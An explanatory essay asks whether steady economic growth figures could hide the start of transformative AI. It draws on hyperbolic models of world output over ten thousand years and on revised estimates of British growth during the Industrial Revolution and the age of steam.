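# Whether steady economic growth would hide the start of transformative AI

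## The question and the measures it depends on

Much of the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy starts from the fact that average income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year since about 1870, and no invention has changed that rate for long. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compared a chart of this growth with the technologies Americans adopted over the same years: electricity, antibiotics, transistors, computers, the internet and the smartphone. None of them raised the growth rate. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy says that anyone who looked for electricity or the computer on a growth chart "would be hard pressed to see much of anything".

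So a reader who had only the chart could not date any of these inventions, although each changed how people lived and worked. People who disagree about whether the same would be true of AI often mean different things by "transformation", "growth figures" and "hiding", and defining these terms resolves some of the disagreement.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. Growth compounds, because next year's 2% is 2% of a larger sum. At a growth rate *g*, doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. At 2%, doubling therefore takes about 35 years, and the steady line on this chart represents a little more than four doublings over 150 years, or an almost twentyfold rise. Jones draws the line on a ratio scale, where equal distances mean equal proportions, so constant growth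 makes a straight line. A technology that permanently raised the growth rate would bend the line upward.

Expectations for how much AI will affect economic growth differ widely. Harford (2025) cites several in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* The investment manager ARK Invest finds growth of 7% a year plausible, and the research organisation Epoch AI has suggested that growth could pass 20% under certain conditions. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about a tenth of a percentage point to the usual growth rate over the next few years.

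| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 | 1.06 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.4 |
| 7% | 10 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 237 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 2,600 |

(Harford says that at 20% children would grow up about 500 times richer than their parents. He gets there by rounding to three doublings a decade; exact compounding gives a bit under half of that, which is hardly less strange.)

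A small increase in the growth rate raises income only gradually. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5% and stayed there, income after ten years would be only 5% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Real GDP removes price changes to measure volume. Because quantities of different goods and services, such as haircuts and tonnes of steel, can't be added together, statisticians weight the growth of each by its current share of spending and update the weights every period, a method called chain-weighting. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI in an interview that "real GDP is not a quantity". It is an index whose weights depend on what people spend money on.

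Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It can diverge from income per person. If AI let people produce the same output in fewer hours and they took the time saved as leisure, labour productivity would rise but real GDP would not.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of more labour and more capital. RAND calls it the "residual" and separates it from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more or better equipment. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, and owners of capital receive a third of national income. Labour then contributes two thirds of 1%, or 0.67 percentage points, and capital a third of 3%, or 1 point. TFP growth is the remaining 1.33 points. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grows by 2%, of which capital deepening accounts for 0.67 points. A boom in building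 data centres could therefore raise labour productivity for a while with no change in TFP.

These series can also move when underlying productivity hasn't changed. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) reports that US labour productivity jumped and then fell back during the pandemic. He thinks most of this movement was spurious and came from changes in which workers were employed and how heavily firms used their capacity. When low-paid workers lose their jobs first, average output per hour rises even though nobody has become more productive.

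### Transformative AI, explosive growth, economic singularity

The funder Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later set a numerical threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it as total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least 3 to 5 times the historical rate, which would be 3% to 5% a year if the historical rate is about 1%.

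The choice between these definitions settles part of the question in advance. If AI must multiply TFP growth to count as transformative, then transformative AI raises TFP growth by definition, and only a gap between true and measured TFP could hide the increase. Karnofsky's definition compares whole transitions and doesn't specify an annual growth rate, so a transformation could begin with decades of unremarkable growth figures. His definition is therefore more useful for asking whether a transformation could be hidden.

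Explosive growth means growth about ten times the modern rate. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson put the threshold at 30% a year for gross world product, the world's total output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds that fall short of an earlier peak. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 90 the next year, that 50% growth would not count. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu used a lower rate sustained for longer, at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. Clancy calculated that ten years of growth at 20% a year would bring about as much progress as ninety years at the old pace.

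The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which computing and AI make growth rise sharply and keep rising, and he has proposed tests for whether it is approaching. The definition depends more on whether the growth rate is rising than on how high it is. An economy that grew at a constant 25% for decades would be explosive without being singular. If growth instead went from 2% to 3% to 5% and onward, the economy might be on the way to a singularity long before anyone called it explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a mathematical version in which yearly additions to output are proportional to output raised to a power above one. This produces hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, so no real economy could follow it to the end.

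### Three readings of the steady line

One reading of steady GDP growth is that it hides change. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had looked for AI in GDP and could not find it, and that he could not find computers or mobile phones there either. He attributes this to slow diffusion. The first iPhone had no App Store, for example, and improvements came and spread so gradually that their effects averaged out into the same exponential growth. He expects growth to stay at about 2% with AI, but he also expects the resulting world to be "extremely foreign".

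Karpathy's version does not require the statistics to be wrong, but others think they are. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by Coyle and Poquiz on what GDP misses, including free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's position was indefensible, partly because it denied the premise of human-level AI. The interview partly supports this objection. When Patel pressed him, Karpathy said AI would manage some things and fail at others, so his 2% forecast is largely about AI that falls short of replacing people.

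*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, instead presents the line as evidence that the effects will be modest. It relies on Jones's observation that growth carried on as before even though a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The post also cites an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher. Whether that gain is modest depends on how long it takes. Spread over twenty years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, close to half of the historical rate. That is still smaller than the recent slowdown in US labour productivity growth, which by Syverson's figures fell to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the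 boom of 1995–2004.

The remaining view is that truly transformative AI would push growth off its steady trend, and fairly quickly. Patel argued to Karpathy that an AI able to replace a human worker differs from earlier technologies because it is labour itself, as if the planet gained ten billion people. Besiroglu's theory is that growth depends on ideas and ideas come from people, whose numbers can grow by only a few per cent a year, whereas firms can build more computers as fast as they can pay for them. Electricity and the computer did not remove the limit set by population because they did not replace people in every kind of work. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income.

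Karpathy disputed the claim that AI differs from earlier technologies because it is labour. He said computing was labour too, since machines took over information processing that people once did by hand, and the growth rate did not change. This is a fair point about partial automation, but the models concern an economy in which machines can do all or nearly all of the work, and the American record since 1870 contains no such case. The steady growth in that record is therefore good evidence about technologies that take over some tasks and much weaker evidence, in either direction, about one that would take over the rest.

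Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to discuss AI that could do most or all human tasks, but Clancy still put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. They disagreed about how fast such AI would overcome regulation, the need for physical experiments, scarce materials and some customers' preference for people. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu allowed for a probability anywhere between 25% and 75%.

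### How a transformation could stay out of the figures

There are four main ways in which large changes in technology could leave measured growth where it was:

1. New technology may only replace older sources of growth that are fading, so that growth holds at 2% when it would otherwise have dropped.
2. Tasks that output cannot do without, and that improve slowly, may hold the whole back however fast the rest improves.
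3. The index gives little weight to whatever becomes cheap, which is why Harford can say that doubling farm productivity again would barely register in GDP.
4. The data are noisy and arrive late, so a real change in trend looks for years like a good run or a measurement error.

These four possibilities have different implications for anyone watching the chart. If slow tasks are holding output back, growth really is slow and the figure is right. The figure is also right if the new technology is replacing fading sources of growth, but the technology's effect is then the difference between actual growth and what growth would have been without it, which the chart can't show. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously for the United States. It points out that part of the growth since the 1950s came from rising education and a rising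 share of effort going into research, and neither can rise forever. Noise is the easiest of the four to understand and the only one that more years of data would resolve. Whether the small weight of cheap goods is an error depends on what one wants GDP to measure.

### Hidden from whom, and for how long

A change can be obvious to the people living through it without showing up in the statistics. People in 1940 knew about electric light without looking at growth figures. Jones gives an example from his own work. In late 2024 he gave an AI model a growth theory problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning, and in five minutes it returned the right answer, with five pages of equations. He adds that he was lucky and that the model does make mistakes. Even so, he saw a change in his own work that no national statistic could have picked up, though experience of one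 job doesn't show whether the whole economy has changed.

The second distinction is between the onset of a transformation and the whole of it, because the same process can be invisible early on and obvious later. If growth started at 2% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year, then after five years it would be 2.5%, and income would be 1.5% higher than under constant 2% growth. An ordinary recession would offset that gap. After ten years, growth would be 3% and the gap 5.5%. After thirty, growth would be 5%, the gap would be 57%, and the acceleration would be obvious.

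Jones's position makes sense only with this distinction. He says his career inclines him to expect the 2% growth trend to hold, yet he thinks AI will change things profoundly over the next 25 years, though not necessarily over the next five. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth could explode, "but slowly". Patel, who expects a break from that trend, likewise says that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would find no single decisive invention.

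Explosive growth would be visible in the statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what competent statistical agencies measure, and if world output doubled every two or three years, disputes about price indexes would be too small to obscure it. Karpathy's forecast is easier to refute because it covers the whole transition, so a decade of American growth at 4% or 5%, driven by AI, would refute it. The claim that only the onset would stay hidden is safer and harder to test, since it fits any number of years of 2% growth as long as growth accelerates afterwards. Anyone who makes this claim should estimate how many years that would take.

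## World output over ten thousand years

The American growth line covers 150 years. Estimates of world output go back ten thousand years, and over that span steady growth is the exception. The growth rate rose over thousands of years, climbed steeply after about 1700 and stopped rising around 1960. These estimates give some idea of how long growth can accelerate before anyone could detect it.

### The estimates

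Nobody measured world output before the twentieth century, so economic historians multiply estimated population by estimated income per person. Angus Maddison's estimates go back to the year 1, and Bradford DeLong's go back a million years. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, DeLong combined recent GDP figures with older population estimates and crude guesses at income.

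David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, starts its series in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each living on $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence in 1990 prices. World output was therefore $1.6 billion. It reached $741 billion by 1820 and $73.6 trillion by 2019. Growth averaged 0.05% a year up to 1820 and 2.3% a year from then to 2019.

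Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the early output figures are little more than population figures multiplied by a constant. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, admitted how hypothetical their early estimates were.

### A growth rate that rises with size

Hyperbolic growth comes from an equation in which the growth rate depends on size:

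growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. If *B* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as *y* rises, and the solution is

*y* = [*sB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which *y* becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 1 / [*B*(*T* − *t*)], so it depends only on how many years remain until *T*. Each time the remaining years halve, the growth rate doubles.

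Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They argued that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, so more people might mean faster growth. Their fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

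The population curve reaches infinity late in 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. On this curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that date, so population doubles in about half the remaining time.

| Starting year | Growth rate | Years to double | Growth over the next 60 years | Growth rate 60 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1,020 | 3% | 0.05% |
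| 1000 | 0.10% | 517 | 6% | 0.10% |
| 1690 | 0.29% | 170 | 21% | 0.36% |
| 1800 | 0.44% | 114 | 36% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 0.78% | 64 | 89% | 1.48% |
| 1960 | 1.48% | 34 | 850% | 14.4% |

On this curve, someone born in the year 1000 who lived to sixty would have seen the world's population grow by 6%. One bad harvest or epidemic could hide that growth, which is smaller than the typical 7% gap between the formula and its data. Someone born in 1690 would have seen population grow by a fifth, but the growth rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither would have become noticeably richer, since the extra output went to feeding extra people.

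Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using their equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the final date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. But this assumes that Charlemagne had the equation. Without it, he would have had to detect a very slow rise in a growth rate of 0.08% a year.

### The break around 1960

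The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the actual figure of about 3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. Its "doomsday", Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. That day, the Polish site Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion and cited a United Nations projection of a peak near 10.3 billion in 2084.

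Von Foerster never expected an infinite population, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported when the paper appeared. The paper recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

Population growth began to slow decades before the size of the population fell below the curve. By Roodman's figures, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), puts the peak in the early 1960s. Yet in 1987 Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still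 ahead of the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK dates the shortfall from around 1993.

The growth rates explain the delay of about 25 years. In 1968 the formula implied growth of 1.7%, so actual growth of 2.1% was pushing population further above the curve. The formula's growth rate did not reach 2.1% until 1980. Even after actual growth fell below the formula's rate, population stayed above the curve until the gap closed. Someone who checked only total population in 1990 would have concluded that growth was still accelerating, more than twenty years after it had begun to slow.

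Output also departed from its long-run path, though less abruptly. AI Impacts finds that growth accelerated more slowly during the twentieth century and that the growth rate itself has fallen over the past half-century. Roodman fits a hyperbola to world output, and the curve reaches infinity in 2047. On that curve, output would have been growing at a little over 6% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

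### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of producing a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once it exists. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. If population expands whenever there is more food, keeping income at subsistence, it can grow only as fast as technology allows. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *B* equal to 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates covering a million years. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that Kremer's estimate of *B*, using data up to 1960, was 1.22.

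A small example from Roodman shows why ideas matter so much. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output has therefore grown ninefold in the second generation, compared with fourfold in the first.

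Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result because labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain than constant growth, which economists get only by assuming it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but growth has still been roughly constant for the past century and a half.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy offers an explanation for both patterns. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. From about 1880, people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Growth there stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Fertility fell later in the world as a whole. The average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and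 a half by the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

Davidson asks whether AI could close the loop again, with output buying more AI researchers in place of people, much as in Besiroglu's theory. Although the original loop has broken, the long record is still evidence of what such a loop does to growth. He concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also reports a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but he adds that nobody had shown those experts the data from before 1900 or asked them about explosive growth.

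### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Roodman added chance to the hyperbola. In his model, wars, plagues and lucky inventions push output up or down at every moment, and each shock affects later growth. When he ran the model from 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity before 3000 BCE in one simulation and had not reached it by 5000 CE in others. Fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, the model gives a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, translates this into a 50% probability of 30% annual growth by 2043.

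The model also puts the probability that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own test suggests that it is partly wrong. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 landed at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, three given readings in a row would all land that high about once in a thousand times. The four readings since 1990 were all low. The nineteenth century and recent decades therefore look like breaks from the earlier pattern, in opposite directions.

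Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history consists of separate growth modes, roughly those of foragers, farmers and industry, each growing exponentially at its own rate. In his model, the faster modes exist from the start but are too small to affect total output until one outgrows the rest. He extrapolated from the earlier transitions to suggest that the next mode would double the economy within days. This is a very loose guess because it rests on so few transitions.

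Yakovenko (2025) refits the population data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and also finds distinct periods. In his fit, growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly until a sudden change around 1693. Von Foerster and colleagues projected their hyperbola back over two thousand years, but Yakovenko finds it only after that change. On his parameters, annual population growth jumped from about 0.09% to 0.39%, which he attributes to the beginnings of industry and the use of fossil fuels.

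In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the early data can support any particular curve. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

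The evidence that growth accelerated early depends heavily on a guess about the population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is absurd, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase over the earlier period, and the evidence of acceleration mostly disappears. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this point about the data when he commented on Garfinkel's essay. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth modes and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better.

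Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. The growth rate doesn't have to be exactly proportional to the size of the economy for output to reach infinity at a finite date, because any *B* above zero is enough. He also wanted critics to state a full statistical model, including the errors, so that data could count against it. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and noted that Hanson's episodes also suggest another explosion.

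His point about *B* is correct, but the data before 1700 still can't show whether growth was accelerating smoothly, in steps or hardly at all. When Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700, his estimate of *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. The much faster growth after 1700 is not disputed.

### How quickly a new acceleration would show

People missed earlier accelerations partly because growth was so slow. In Yakovenko's fit, population growth quadrupled around 1693 but was still below 0.4% a year. World output now grows at about 3% a year, so quadrupling would take it to 12%, which no statistical office could overlook. So although no one in 1700 could have noticed a change, this is weak evidence that people today would miss one.

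A gradual acceleration could still escape notice for some time. If the world economy returned to a hyperbola with Roodman's *B* of 0.55, growth would take 15 years to rise from 3% to 4%. A run of good years or rapid catch-up in poor countries could explain a rise that small. Reaching 30% would take another 39 years. The same curve takes about 5,450 years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% and 545 years to go from 0.3% to 3%, in line with Davidson's description of the historical record.

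A new growth mode would give much less warning. A comment in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Suppose it doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%. When it makes up 0.1% of output, total growth is 3.1%, and nobody looking at the total would see it. Three and a half years later it makes up 1% of output and growth is 4%. Growth passes 30% about five and a half years after that. (This assumes that its share of spending keeps up with its volume, which falling prices could prevent, and that shortages elsewhere don't slow it down.)

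World growth would reach 4% either four decades or less than six years before explosive growth, depending on which pattern the economy followed. The estimates of output over ten thousand years are too rough to show which is more likely. In the second case, total output would be a poor early sign, because the new sector would have been doubling every year well before it raised world growth by a tenth of a percentage point.

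## Britain's Industrial Revolution in the growth figures

Cotton spinning in late eighteenth-century Britain was a small sector of this kind, growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, the same year James Watt patented an improved steam engine. Crafts (2014) reports in *Industrialization* that Britain made 2% of the world's industrial goods in 1750 and 20% in 1860. Almost everyone agrees that this was a transformation, and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark. Yet on current estimates, British output per person grew little, if any, faster between 1801 and 1830 than it had before 1760.

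### How the estimates fell

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the growth estimates that a generation of historians relied on. Harley explains in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History* that they had few records of eighteenth-century output, so they used substitutes. They used population for most of farming and services, which together made up nearly three quarters of the index in 1700. They used the sum of imports and exports for traded manufactures, and excise taxes for goods sold at home. The index speeds up in the 1740s because population did, and again in the 1780s and 1790s because trade did. Harley thinks Deane and Cole came close to arguing in a circle when they then explained growth by population and trade.

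Older estimates for the nineteenth century were made by adding up wages and property incomes from censuses and income-tax assessments, then removing price changes. They put labour productivity growth at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts it at 0.31% a year using newer data. Over thirty years, output per worker rises by 47% at the older rate and 10% at the newer one.

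An older index of industrial output, by Walther Hoffmann, also rose too fast. His series covered only 56% of industry, and he scaled them all up to represent the whole, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. If cotton and iron made up 10% of industry and grew at 6% a year while everything else grew at 1%, industry would grow at 1.5%, but Hoffmann's method would give 1.9%. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley scaled up only the other industries. Crafts also lowered the estimates for services, and in 1992 he and Harley published joint figures for the whole economy.

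Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, then built the first annual series. For farming, they multiplied acreages by crop yields and animal numbers by the meat, milk and wool each animal produced, using farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of what people owned when they died). For services, they combined measures of trade and transport with government spending, housing and population. They weighted the sectors by their shares of output in 1700, 1759, 1801 and 1841.

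| Period | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | GDP per person, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 1.22% |

The two sets of GDP growth figures differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen took many of their industrial series from Crafts, Harley and their co-authors. The estimates of growth per person also depend on which years are compared. When Broadberry and van Leeuwen use ten-year averages instead of single years, their estimate rises from 0.25% to 0.42% for the period after 1801 and falls from 0.31% to 0.21% for the period before 1760.

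If growth was slower during the Industrial Revolution, Britain must have been richer before it, because the estimates all end at roughly the same mid-nineteenth-century income. In another reassessment from 2014, Crafts reports that industry was already considerably larger in the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had assumed. He therefore raised his estimate of productivity growth within industry, but still concluded that overall growth was slow.

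### When productivity began to rise

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid output records. They work from English wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured of all series over such a long period. When the amount of land is fixed, more workers means less land for each, so wages fall unless productivity rises. In logarithms, their simplest equation is

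*w* = φ + *a* − α*l*

where *w* is the real wage, *a* is productivity, *l* is the number of workers, φ is a constant and α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. One way they estimate α is from the Black Death, which killed workers and left the land. Any change in wages that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity. If α were 0.5, for example, and a decade brought 10% more people with no fall in wages, productivity must have risen by about 5%.

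Plague halved the English population after 1300 and wages rose, then the population recovered and wages fell back. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had started, which suggests that productivity hadn't changed. After that, the population grew without wages falling. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, 2% a decade (about 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade (about 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860.

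They have changed their date for the later acceleration between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduced an abstract that reported growth of 4% a decade until 1810 and a rapid acceleration afterwards. In a later draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimated growth of 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The estimated start of the acceleration moved forty years earlier and then back again.

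The size of the acceleration depends on an assumption about land. Bouscasse and colleagues allow land to matter less to production after 1760, which explains much of the faster growth in output. If they didn't, they would find a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. They also assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which they admit is a strong assumption for this period. They find that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850, whereas Gregory Clark, who averages wages, rents and returns to capital, finds that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

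### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to labour productivity. One part of the contribution comes from giving each worker more steam power, which Crafts calculates by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by engine owners' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830 steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but engine owners received only 0.4% of national income from their engines, so this part was under 0.02 percentage points a year. The other part comes from cheaper power. Crafts sets it to zero for those years because a horsepower cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830.

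| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its greatest effect 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and more of that effect came from railways than from factory engines. In 1830 Britain had only 160,000 horsepower of steam power, no more than it had from water wheels. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as its predecessor for the same power, and high-pressure engines later cut coal use by more than half again. But textile mills could not use high pressure economically until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. In 1870 almost half of all steam power was still used in mining and cotton.

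These figures leave out any benefit that other industries got from steam without paying for it. Before 1850 that benefit was probably small, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The figures also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. If mill owners had built more water wheels instead, Britain would have lost even less from not having steam than the figures suggest.

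Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts notes that this didn't apply to steam in 1800, because steam couldn't be seen everywhere either. The growth figures for 1800 don't show a steam revolution because it hadn't happened yet. This also makes it hard to credit engines with much of the decline in land's importance before 1830, although Bouscasse and colleagues link that decline to the spread of steam power. Coal could have replaced some land without engines, since people also burned it for heat in place of wood.

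### The arithmetic of a small, fast sector

A sector that makes up 1% of output and grows by 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to total growth. If the whole economy grows by 1% a year, the sector's share of output at constant prices rises by a factor of 1.10/1.01 each year. The share takes ln 10 / ln(1.10/1.01), or about 27 years, to reach 10%.

That calculation holds total growth at 1%, which would require growth in the rest of the economy to fall to zero. A more natural assumption is that the rest keeps growing at 0.9%.

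| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 28 | 10.2% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 24.2% | 3.1% |

In the first ten years, the fast sector raises total growth by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the next thirty, it raises growth by two percentage points. The sector takes longer to noticeably affect total growth if its goods get cheaper. If its prices fell by 5% a year relative to everything else, it would need about 68 years to reach a tenth of spending.

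Britain's new industries did not stay as small as 1% for long, but they remained smaller than people tend to imagine. Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. More people worked in domestic service and distribution than in these industries, and technology changed little in most services other than transport.

### What people saw at the time

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that economic progress was often too gradual to notice between nearby dates, so one had to compare periods far apart. The decline of one trade or district could also make people suspect that the whole country was getting poorer. He was certain that England produced much more than it had in 1660, though he complained that every few years someone published a book or pamphlet claiming to prove the opposite. He attributed growth mainly to the division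 of labour, as in his example of a pin workshop. He also thought that a country could eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, and he doubted that the growth of manufacturing helped the labouring poor much. David Ricardo expected that feeding more people would push farming onto worse land and reduce profits, though better machinery could delay this. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* that withdrew his earlier view that machines benefited every class and accepted that they could harm workers.

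Both economists could see machines, but they had little reason to expect lasting prosperity given how little wages had risen so far. In the series Crafts uses, real earnings were only 12% higher in 1820 than in 1770.

Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, formed a different expectation after touring factories. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he wrote that steam had already added the equivalent of millions of workers to Britain's population, and that advances in knowledge would make further advances easier. This is close to Patel's argument that AI would be like adding workers. Babbage wrote this just before growth picked up, although Crafts estimates that steam had done very little for national productivity by then.

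The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1837 and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845, but it became standard in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, more than a century after Arkwright's patent.

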